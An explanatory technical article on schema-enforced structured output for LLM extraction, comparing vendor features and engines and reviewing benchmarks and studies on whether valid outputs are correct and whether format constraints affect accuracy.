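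For extraction, all of these corrections take a lot of computation because c depends on the source. Results from one contract can't be reused for the next, so 5,000 contracts would need 5,000 separate series of attempts. It usually takes less computation to prompt the model so that it rarely favors an invalid token. If the prompt asks for an integer without a thousands comma, c is close to 1 for the tokens that the model rates most likely, and masking and Q nearly coincide. Good format instructions are therefore still useful when a mask enforces the schema.

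### JSON mode, tool calls and enforced schemas

Vendors offer several features with similar names, and only some of them enforce a schema. JSON mode guarantees that the output parses, but not that it has the right keys or types. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function that the developer has described, such as `save_contract`, with the extracted values as its arguments. In an ordinary tool call, the function's schema influences the arguments but doesn't constrain them. Anthropic's documentation, *Structured outputs*, gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but may receive "two" or "2" as text. Setting the option `strict` to true turns on the mask and guarantees the number 2. Developers who have no function to call can apply the mask to the model's answer instead.

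| Feature | What the software enforces | Can the output contain `"quantity": "1,200"`? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON mode | The output is JSON | Yes |
| Ordinary tool call | No match with the schema | Yes |
| Strict tool call | The arguments fit the schema | No |
| Schema-enforced answer | The whole answer fits the schema | No |

Open-source software enforced schemas before the large vendors did. Willard and Louf released their method in July 2023 in the Python library Outlines, which works with any model whose token probabilities are accessible. OpenAI introduced JSON mode later that year and Structured Outputs in August 2024. In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the older model gpt-4-0613 produced a matching output in less than 40% of cases. Training raised this to 93% for a new version of GPT-4o, and the mask raised it to 100%. Most of the improvement came before enforcement, but OpenAI judged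 93% too unreliable for developers to build on. OpenAI describes a plain mask, without the kind of correction that Park and colleagues propose.

XGrammar, an open-source engine designed for speed, followed in November 2024. Google already had a schema feature for its Gemini models, and in November 2025 its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced support for more of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic released a test version of its own schema feature for two Claude models the same month. An update to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) dates the general release to February 2026, and the feature now covers all Claude models on Anthropic's own platform.

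These products combine the mask with other measures. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model receives a format instruction even if the developer has written none. The vendors also have to compile each new schema, which delays the first request. OpenAI announced that the delay would be under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic keeps a compiled schema for 24 hours after its last use. A department will hardly notice the delay if it sends 5,000 contracts with the same schema, but it will if it generates a new schema for each document.

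### How well the engines work

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of engines. It collected 9,558 real schemas, from small function definitions to configuration files with hundreds of fields, and tested six systems on most of them. Four were open-source: Outlines, XGrammar, llama.cpp's grammar module, and Guidance, whose engine is also available separately as llguidance. The other two were the structured-output features of OpenAI and Gemini.

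A schema counted as covered if the system accepted it and the output then passed an independent validator. The open-source engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and had 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate output. The table gives the share of schemas covered in three collections from the code-sharing site GitHub.

| System | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
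|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| llama.cpp | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| Outlines | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 12% | 9% |

Outlines did worse than no enforcement, mainly because it ran out of time. Some common features, such as a minimum list length or a fixed set of permitted values, took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes. OpenAI's figures are low because it rejected most schemas at the outset, including 70% of the smallest ones in the table. When it accepted a schema, the output was valid in at least 92% of cases in these collections. The comparison with the open-source engines is only rough, since OpenAI's feature ran with a different and much stronger model.

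Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features with examples of valid and invalid data. An engine that accepts a schema can still be over-constrained, meaning it blocks valid data (such as null in a field that may be null), or under-constrained, meaning it lets invalid data through. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and was under-constrained in one. Guidance's pattern is usually safer for extraction, because a developer will see an error when a schema is rejected but gets no warning when an engine ignores a rule.

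Speed depends heavily on the engine. With Llama 3.1 8B and the schemas of 10–30 fields, the model alone took a median of 15.8 milliseconds per token. llama.cpp took 27.2 and Outlines 39.8, but Guidance took 7.4. Guidance saves time by skipping the model wherever the schema leaves just one possibility. For example, once the supplier's name is complete, the next key has to be "quantity", so the engine can insert it. XGrammar needed a different setup, in which it took 65.6 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 42.0. All these tests ran one request at a time on one graphics processor, so they don't show how the engines perform on a busy server.

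The benchmark also includes three reasoning tasks, run with Llama 3.1 8B, to test whether enforcement affects the answers. The model had to return a JSON object with its reasoning and answer.

| Task | No enforcement | Range across four engines |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% |
| School maths problems | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

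Guidance scored highest on each task. Geng and colleagues think this may be due to token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose it again, so that an awkward token boundary doesn't disrupt the output. Most of the gains are small, and none of the tasks is extraction.

Guidance's success calls for some caution because most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, where Guidance originated, and the benchmark is hosted on Guidance's GitHub account. The vendors' figures are also out of date. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, quotes an earlier limit of 100 fields and five levels of nesting, while the current limits are 5,000 fields and ten levels. Even so, Ferguson and colleagues found a drop in valid outputs in 2026, which shows that rejections are still a problem.

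### Where the guarantee ends

Vendors enforce only part of JSON Schema, and each supports a different part. The table compares the current documentation in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | None; every field is required but may be null | Up to 24 |
| Fields with alternative types, such as string or null | Allowed, no separate limit given | Up to 16 |
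| Minimum and maximum of a number | Enforced | Not supported |
| Minimum length of a list | Enforced | Only 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Allowed | Not supported |
| Overall size | 5,000 fields, ten levels | Limit on the compiled grammar; 180 seconds to compile |

The contract schema fits both vendors' rules, since it has no optional fields and only two that may be null. A longer schema can easily break them. Suppose an insurer wants 50 fields from each claim, and any of them may be missing from the source. OpenAI's rules allow this if all 50 can be null. Anthropic's allow 16 fields with alternative types and 24 optional ones, or at most 40 in all. The insurer would have to split the request or represent missing values another way, such as with an empty string. Anthropic limits these fields because they make the grammar grow quickly, with each optional field roughly doubling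 part of it.

Google's documentation is less specific. In a post on its developer forum, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a user quotes a warning that the system may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that developers have to find the limit by trial and error.

Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer directly sends it a schema with an unsupported rule. But most of the company's programming libraries first remove the rule from the schema and add it to the field's description. A minimum quantity of 100, for example, becomes a format instruction. Some of the libraries then check the finished output against the original schema to detect violations.

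Even supported features have exceptions. Anthropic doesn't guarantee capitalisation in fields with a fixed set of values, so a program that checks for "Late delivery" may receive "Late Delivery". The output also puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer adds an optional reasoning field before a required judgment, the model will write the judgment first, so the reasoning can't inform it. Making both fields required solves this, but Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

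At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a model that declines a request for safety reasons does not have to follow the schema, so its message may not be JSON. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the response with a special stop reason but otherwise treats it as successful and charges for the tokens. A program that processes police or medical records should check for a refusal before parsing the response.

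Length is a more basic limit. The mask keeps a valid ending possible, but it doesn't make the model reach one. If the output hits the maximum number of tokens halfway through a list of 300 invoice items, the closing brackets are missing and the whole object fails to parse. Both companies tell developers to check for this, and Anthropic advises retrying with a higher maximum.

A higher maximum doesn't help if the model never stops. JSON allows any amount of white space between its elements, so a model can produce white space forever without breaking a rule. OpenAI warns that this may happen in JSON mode if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. The model is then unlikely to write a curly bracket, and the mask allows nothing else except white space. OpenAI's interface therefore rejects any JSON-mode request that doesn't contain the word "JSON".

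## Whether a valid output is a correct one

The purchasing department uses one schema for all 5,000 of its contracts, so the correct record for one contract would pass validation for the other 4,999, even though nearly all its values would be wrong for them. A valid output therefore isn't necessarily a correct one. Validity could still be a useful sign of accuracy if the models that follow schemas most reliably also extract most accurately.

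### Valid outputs with wrong values

Singh and colleagues compared validity and accuracy across 21 models. In each task, a model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to answer in JSON. The texts came from Wikipedia paragraphs in 5,000 tasks, PDF pages in 209 and recorded meetings in 115. The models received the PDFs and meetings as written transcripts, so the test measured extraction, not the ability to read images or understand speech. The table shows the most accurate model and the model with the most valid outputs for each type of source.

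| Source | Model | Valid outputs | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GLM-4.7 (most accurate) | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-5.4 (most valid) | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| PDF pages | Gemma 4 31B (both) | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash (most accurate) | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Meetings | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B (joint most valid) | 99.1% | 15.2% |

GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema on the Wikipedia tasks, but only 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. On the meetings, Nemotron produced valid output more often than Gemini but got fewer values right.

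The accuracy figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model gets no credit for answering "United States" where the reference has "American", or for listing the right items in a different order. One of the paper's example schemas has a free-text "reasoning" field, which no model is likely to reproduce word for word. The best score on the meetings was 23.7% under strict scoring and 46.4% on a measure that gives credit for shared words. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, which may have lowered accuracy.

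Many of the errors are real, though. In one meeting, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35". The value is plausible and has the right type, so only comparing it with the transcript would reveal the error.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the meeting tasks with schema enforcement for three models. Because invalid outputs score zero, dividing value accuracy by the share of valid outputs approximates the accuracy of the valid ones. The last column of the table shows this estimate.

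| Model | Valid outputs, without → with enforcement | Value accuracy | Accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many outputs were valid but had almost no effect on how accurate the valid ones were. It's unclear why GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid outputs with enforcement. The test capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, so some may have been cut off before the closing brackets.

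Validity still matters, because an invalid output can lose values that the model read correctly. On the PDF pages, Gemma had the highest value accuracy, almost ten points above GLM-4.7, which came second with 57.5%. But only 84.9% of GLM's outputs were valid. Among valid outputs, the two models were about equally accurate (67.5% for Gemma and 67.7% for GLM), so Gemma's lead came from following the schema more often.

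### Why enforcement lowered the scores on ExtractBench

Enforcement had a much larger effect in the test by Ferguson and colleagues, where valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. The test used 35 PDFs of five types, each type with its own schema. Human annotators spent about 68 hours writing the reference answers, mostly for the financial reports. The table shows the six models' results when the schema was only in the prompt.

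| Documents | Number | Fields in the schema | List items per document | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 12 | 20 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 13 | 16 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 6 | 16 | 310 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 7 | 31 | 44 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Financial reports | 7 | 369 | 182 | 0 of 42 | 0.0% |

The sports results had the most valid outputs but a very low pass rate, partly because the scoring can fail a whole list of athletes for differences in its structure even if most of the individual values are right.

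Long documents were less of a problem than long answers. The credit agreements average 137 pages, but their answers are short, and the Google and OpenAI models passed between 81% and 87% of the fields. The overall pass rate is only 56.3% because Anthropic's interface did not accept PDFs of that length, so both Claude models scored zero. The research papers are much shorter and have a similar number of fields, but one of those fields is a list of references that can run to more than a hundred entries.

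No model produced a valid output for the financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields. The models may still have been able to find the figures. Of the 42 failures, 20 were outputs with a comma before a closing bracket, which a more lenient parser would have accepted, and another 19 were empty responses. These reports account for 84% of all the fields, so they largely determine the benchmark's overall pass rate, which rises from 4.6% to 28.0% without them.

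With enforcement, the financial reports still yielded no valid outputs. Valid outputs for résumés fell from 26 to zero because all three vendors rejected the schema. The Claude models also lost their seven valid outputs for research papers. The Google and OpenAI models gained three valid outputs on the remaining documents, for a net loss of 30.

The drop in correct fields came entirely from the résumés. With the schema in the prompt, the models got 844 fields right, 240 of them in résumés. With enforcement, they got 608 right, none of them in résumés. On the other three types of document, where enforcement worked for at least some models, the total hardly changed, going from 604 to 608. These counts are based on the results for individual models. The paper's printed totals for research papers and sports results, 14.7% and 7.3%, don't match those results, which average 24.5% and 12.2%.

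Individual models changed a lot, however. The table gives the share of fields passed without and with enforcement.

| Model | Credit agreements | Research papers | Sports results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% → 88.5% | 5.2% → 9.4% | 13.3% → 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% → 83.8% | 47.9% → 54.2% | 18.3% → 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% → 83.1% | 6.2% → 51.0% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.9% → 70.0% | 0.0% → 32.3% | 3.3% → 3.3% |
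| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 16.7% → 0.0% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 13.3% → 16.7% |

Enforcement produced the biggest gain for GPT-5.2 on research papers, raising its correct fields from 6 to 49. The model gave a valid output for only one of the six papers without enforcement, and must have done so for at least four with it, since each paper has only 16 fields. At least part of the gain therefore came from having more valid outputs.

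GPT-5's drop on credit agreements is the main evidence that enforcement can make the content worse. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that tracking the grammar may leave the model less capacity to attend to the document. This is conjecture, and it fits poorly with how enforcement works, because software outside the model tracks the grammar. The mask can still distort the content, as in the example of the quantity 1,200, but the experiment doesn't test for that. The drop is 22 fields, about as many as GPT-5 normally got right in two agreements, so two invalid outputs could explain it.

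### Newer systems

All six of these models are now out of date. LlamaIndex, a company that sells extraction software, has since published two benchmarks with newer models. For the first, which is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) ran 14 systems on 370 business documents with 67 schemas. LlamaIndex's own product came first, so the ranking calls for some caution, but the other systems' failures are still informative.

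Large schemas remained a problem in mid-2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash, using Google's schema feature, returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields. Qwen3.6 35B, an open model using the XGrammar engine, completed all 35 and reached an F1 score of 87.8%. This suggests that the problem comes from particular vendors' limits, not from masking itself.

The benchmark also shows how much a valid output can leave out. On documents of more than 50 pages, most of the values Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were right (83.7% precision on average), but it missed nearly three quarters of what it should have found (26.5% recall). On tables of more than a thousand rows, its F1 score was 1.5%. A schema usually allows a list of any length, so an output with the first 40 rows of a 2,000-row table is valid. A developer would have to know the number of rows in advance to set a minimum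 length.

The second benchmark, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers the models of late 2026. It tested 18 systems on 100 artificial documents containing 144,141 values. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Opus 5.5 did best, getting 61 documents completely right, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra got 59. Their average F1 scores were 93.1% and 96.3% respectively, but a single wrong value keeps a document from counting as completely right. The agents received the schema as a file and could write programs to check their own work, so the test doesn't show what enforcing the schema would have added.

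One of the documents is a report of a fund's holdings followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. The correct value of one holding is therefore 164,865, from a table on page 32, rather than the 181,170 in the original table on page 5. Both numbers occur in the document and fit the schema. A system that overlooks the last restatement would get 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong.

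These documents are harder than ordinary business documents. The researchers looked for tasks that few or none of their trial systems could complete perfectly, then included some of the same systems in the final test. Still, the results show that even the strongest current models can return well-formed records with wrong values when the meaning of a number depends on a rule elsewhere in the document.

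### Correct values in the wrong record

A model can also copy a value correctly but put it in the wrong record. Suppose the department's database groups orders by supplier, and two suppliers each have an "order 1". If the model swaps the two orders, every value still has the right type and occurs in the source, so neither a schema validator nor a search of the source would find the error.

In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang and colleagues had models turn a flat list of records into nested JSON, and distinguished this error, misfiling, from broken nesting, which looks similar. A misfiled record, like the swapped orders, is under the wrong parent in an otherwise intact structure. In broken nesting, the model closes a bracket too early or too late, so whole groups end up at the wrong level. A schema that sets the levels can prevent broken nesting but not misfiling, because it doesn't specify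 which order belongs to which supplier.

To test how much enforcement helps, the researchers gave two models 48 tasks with 48 records each. The records were already in the desired output order, which nearly eliminates misfiling. The table shows how many tasks each model got completely right as the decoding rules became stricter.

| What the software enforced | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
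| Nothing | 11 | 22 |
| Valid JSON | 10 | 22 |
| The nesting and key names | 12 | 48 |
| The nesting, key names and number of top-level groups | 48 | 48 |

Requiring valid JSON made no real difference, since the wrongly nested outputs were already valid JSON. Enforcing the nesting solved the problem for Ministral but not for Gemma. Each task had two top-level groups of 24 records. Without constraints, Gemma often closed the first group's container too early and wrote the second group at the wrong level. Enforcing the nesting prevented this, but in 36 of the 48 tasks Gemma then ended its output without one of the groups.

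For Gemma, enforcement thus replaced an error that a validator would catch with one that it would miss. The wrongly nested output was invalid but still contained the data, while the new output is valid but missing half the records. Enforcing the number of groups fixed this, but only because the number was known from the input. In ordinary extraction, a developer may not know how many suppliers a document mentions. If the document gives a total, a program can at least compare it with the output.

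Misfiling needs a different remedy, the combination of sorted input and flat entries described earlier. This combination also worked on real data about the atoms in proteins, where it raised the number of tasks that the three small models got completely right from 18, 22 and 7 out of 48 to all 48 for each model.

Telling the model to be careful helped much less. An instruction to check each record's full path before answering raised the share of correctly placed values by about three percentage points over a general instruction to check the output, a difference that could be due to chance.

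The models misfiled more often when trips in a set of public transport data had short labels, such as "t1", that recurred under different routes. An entry that includes the supplier's name is therefore probably safer than one labelled only "order 1". In all these tasks, the models received complete records and only had to rearrange them, so the results don't show how often models misfile records they extract from ordinary text.

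### When constraints do raise accuracy

An ordinary schema improves accuracy only slightly because it contains little information about the right answer, but a constraint that rules out most wrong answers can improve it much more.

An early example is *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, 2023). In one task, models had to extract facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a company, "product or material produced" and a drink. Every name had to exactly match an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The catalogue of allowed entries had 2.7 million names of people, places and things, and 888 relations, far too many to list in a prompt. The constraint blocked every token that couldn't lead to a name in the catalogue.

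With four examples in the prompt, the constraint raised LLaMA-33B's F1 score from 17.5% to 36.0%, slightly above the 34.8% of a smaller model trained specifically for this kind of extraction. Precision rose from 14.1% to 39.3%, while recall rose less, from 23.1% to 33.2%. A model may correctly identify that a company makes a drink but write the relation as "produces", which isn't in the catalogue. The constraint then leads it to the official name, in effect supplying information that the model lacks.

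In a second task, accuracy rose with the amount of information in the constraint. The models had to decide which catalogue entry a word in a text referred to, such as whether "DC" meant direct current. LLaMA-33B was right in 54.1% of cases without a constraint, 68.2% when it had to choose a name from the whole catalogue, and 80.3% when it had to choose from a short list of candidates for that word.

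The third task was to parse a sentence into a grammatical tree. The constraint ensured that the brackets matched and that every word appeared, but it didn't specify which words belonged together. With the constraint, the share of valid trees rose from 64.2% to 100%, but the F1 score rose only from 42.9% to 54.6%. Specialised models scored above 95%.

Geng, Josifoski and colleagues also found an extreme case of valid but useless output. For both the triplets and the trees, the constrained models ranked an empty output highest. An empty list of facts is valid because some texts contain none. The software ranked complete outputs by their total probability, which falls with every token because each step multiplies it by a number below 1. Ending at once was therefore more probable than any particular list of facts, and the researchers had to adjust the scores to favour longer outputs. The LLaMA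 models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of these gains is mainly of historical interest.

A catalogue helps only if it contains the right answer. In an example from Šakota and West (2025), *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, the text mentions Carol Dollard, who works for PepsiCo but isn't in the catalogue. The model extracts her name correctly when unconstrained, but when its output is constrained to the catalogue, it writes "Carol" and then completes the name as Carol Douglas, a different person who is in the catalogue. In another fact in the same output, the constraint correctly changes "produces" to "product or material produced".

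The researchers measured this effect by removing some names from the catalogue at random. The table gives F1 scores for a model trained to extract triplets and for their own method, BoostCD.

| Method | No names removed | Some names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no constraint | 39.8% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary model with constraint | 42.6% | 20.3% |
| BoostCD with constraint | 55.3% | 42.0% |

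The constraint helped the ordinary model a little when the catalogue was complete, but not when names were missing. The model should have left out facts about people and things not in the catalogue, but it had learned to extract every fact in the text.

A purchasing department could have the same problem if it restricted the model to names on its list of existing suppliers. If Baker - Lowe Ltd. is on the list, the constraint prevents the model from changing the spacing. If it's a new supplier and the closest name on the list is Baker & Law Ltd., the model may choose that name, and the order will go to the wrong account. The model therefore needs an option for suppliers that aren't on the list.

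BoostCD handles names missing from the catalogue by running the model twice, with and without the constraint. A second model then reads the source and both outputs and writes the final answer. The first model writes Carol Dollard without the constraint and Carol Douglas with it, which suggests that the catalogue has no entry for the person in the text. The second model can learn this pattern from training examples in which the researchers removed names from the catalogue, so it doesn't need to memorise the catalogue.

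On 50 passages from real Wikipedia articles, the ordinary model confused similar names in 9% of passages and BoostCD in none. Facts unrelated to the passage appeared in 60% of the ordinary model's outputs and 28% of BoostCD's, and further training on examples closer to real text reduced BoostCD's share to 8%. The F1 score rose from 8.8% to 19.3% with BoostCD and to 34.9% with the extra training. Because there were so few passages, the 34.9% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. BoostCD requires training a second model and running three generations for every text.

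## Whether format requirements make answers worse

A format requirement could lower accuracy even when every output is valid, because it can prevent the model from writing out its working. Suppose the supply contract also sets a price of €14.50 per unit, and the purchasing department wants the total. A model that answers freely can write "1,200 units at €14.50 each come to €17,400" and take the total from that. If the JSON has only a field for the total, the model must give the answer without writing the calculation first.

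Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much format requirements reduce accuracy, and why. Some measured a loss when the prompt merely asked for a format, others measured it mainly when a mask enforced the format, and others found that the loss disappeared when both conditions used the same prompt.

### The first results and the reply

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three kinds of reasoning task: school maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking shuffled objects. The models answered either in free text or in JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows the results when JSON was requested in the prompt but not enforced by a mask. Each figure is an average over several prompt wordings.

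| Model | School maths, text → JSON | Last letters, text → JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% → 89.2% | 65.4% → 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% → 84.2% | 56.8% → 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% → 49.3% | 56.7% → 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% → 23.4% | 57.7% → 56.7% |

These losses don't all have the same cause. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the maths problems didn't parse, so syntax errors probably caused much of its loss. On the last-letter task, Llama's JSON almost always parsed, so the answers themselves were worse. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5 averaged 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between prompts.

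JSON mode, which guarantees only that the output parses, usually gave even lower scores, although Llama did better with it on the maths problems (65.4%). GPT-3.5 fell to 1.8% on the last-letter task. Tam and colleagues found that it had put the answer before the reasoning every time, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

In classification tasks, by contrast, format requirements could improve accuracy. In one task, models chose a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Gemini 1.5 Flash was correct in 41.6% of cases when it answered in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that the format helped by narrowing the range of possible answers.

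The paper also tested OpenAI's schema enforcement, then new, with GPT-4o mini. Even here, the strictest form of control was not the most harmful. On the maths problems, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.2% when the prompt asked for a format and 91.7% with the enforced schema. On the last-letter task, the enforced schema did best, at 86.1% compared with 83.1% for free text.

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines library, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the comparison was unfair because the prompts were different. The free-text prompt told the model to think step by step and showed where to put the answer. A JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task said only "You must use the tool", without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields.

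Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the JSON format and a worked example, then reran the three tasks with Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a gap of four points is about six questions. These results are good evidence that enforcement did no harm here, but weak evidence for Kurt's claim that it improves accuracy. The company also sells structured generation, and Kurt's schema helped somewhat by allowing only answers of four capital letters.

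Changing the prompt affected accuracy more than adding the mask did. On the last-letter task, switching from the free-text prompt to the JSON prompt raised accuracy from 66% to 73% without the mask. Adding the mask raised accuracy by two percentage points with the free-text prompt and four with the JSON prompt.

Kurt also showed how much a score can depend on the program that extracts the answers. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to find the answer in each output, which gave an accuracy of 57% on one set of recorded free-text answers. On the same set, a strict search for the requested wording gave 35%, because it missed answers such as "AAA R", and a more flexible search gave 61%.

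### Whether the request or the mask causes the loss

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two possible causes by comparing free text with the output from a prompt that asked for a format, then adding a mask to the same prompt. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX formats with a place for reasoning before the answer.

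Six of the models, all open and with 3 to 32 billion parameters, averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask enforced it. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. The other three showed a loss only with the mask.

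A likely reason is that asking for a format changes how much the model writes. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted output was shorter than the free one. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

Enforcement had a larger effect than average when models answered competition maths problems in JSON. The six models lost an average of about 7 points with the request alone and about 11 with the mask. For SmolLM3 3B, the mask nearly doubled the loss, from 11.9 to 22.8 points.

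The other four models were commercial. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format than when they answered in free text. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforced JSON didn't hurt the three newer models much, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths with enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output focused on JSON.

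Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about open models. The experiment used 200 school maths problems, with five runs per condition.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

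Here the request helped two of the models, and the mask lowered the accuracy of all three. The evidence for a loss comes mainly from Llama, which dropped 25 points, since Qwen's loss is small and Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy. *JSONSchemaBench* had found small gains from enforcement with the same Llama model on school maths, using a JSON object with room for reasoning, so enforcement does not always lower that model's accuracy.

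Such experiments can easily go wrong. In an earlier run of Verma's, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, far below its usual result of about 92%. Its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, was still on, and the model reached the output length limit before it gave an answer. Verma noticed the implausible score and repeated the test with thinking turned off.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. Developers use models this small on phones and other devices with little memory. The enforced schema had a field for the answer but none for reasoning. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but had a wrong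 answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

The effect varied by model. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 20 points and the larger Qwen2.5 3B lost 15.3, while SmolLM2 1.7B gained because it had followed the prompt's format so poorly.

The three studies differ in more than their conclusions.

| Study | Open models | Tasks | Room to reason in the format | Further loss from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six, 3B–32B | Hard maths, science, logic | Yes, before the answer | 1.6 points on average |
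| Verma | Three, 8B–20B | School maths | Not specified | 1.2 to 25.3 points |
| Ray | Three, 0.5B–1.7B | Short artificial problems | None | 8.7 points on average |

Ray's schema left no room for intermediate steps, which explains much of that study's result, since a small model can't reliably do two steps of arithmetic without writing anything down. Lee and colleagues' formats left room for reasoning, so their mask limited the model less. The remaining disagreement comes largely from differences in which outputs each study counted as correct.

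### When a mask can't lower accuracy

The proof in *Constrained Decoding* by Nguyen and colleagues that masking can't lower accuracy depends on several conditions. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, and Y* the correct answer as a sequence of T tokens. Because the mask divides by Z_t, the total probability of the allowed tokens, at each step, the probability of the whole correct answer becomes:

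P_mask(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z_t along the path to the correct answer is greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers the probability of Y*. The probability rises if the mask blocks a token with nonzero probability at any step on that path.

The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are the same in both conditions, that the constraint allows a correct answer, and that the scorer accepts only answers in the form the constraint allows. Suppose a model is asked for a contract's total in JSON. It starts with `{` in 70% of cases and then gives the right total half the time. In the other 30%, it starts with a word, and the scorer rejects the output because it isn't JSON. Accuracy without a mask is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The mask forces the model to start with `{`, so accuracy rises to 0.35/0.7 = 0.5.

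Now suppose the outputs that start with a word contain free reasoning and reach the right total 90% of the time. If the scorer accepts the right total wherever it appears, accuracy is 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62 without the mask and still 0.5 with it.

| What the scorer accepts | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Only valid JSON | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| The right total in any form | 0.62 | 0.50 |

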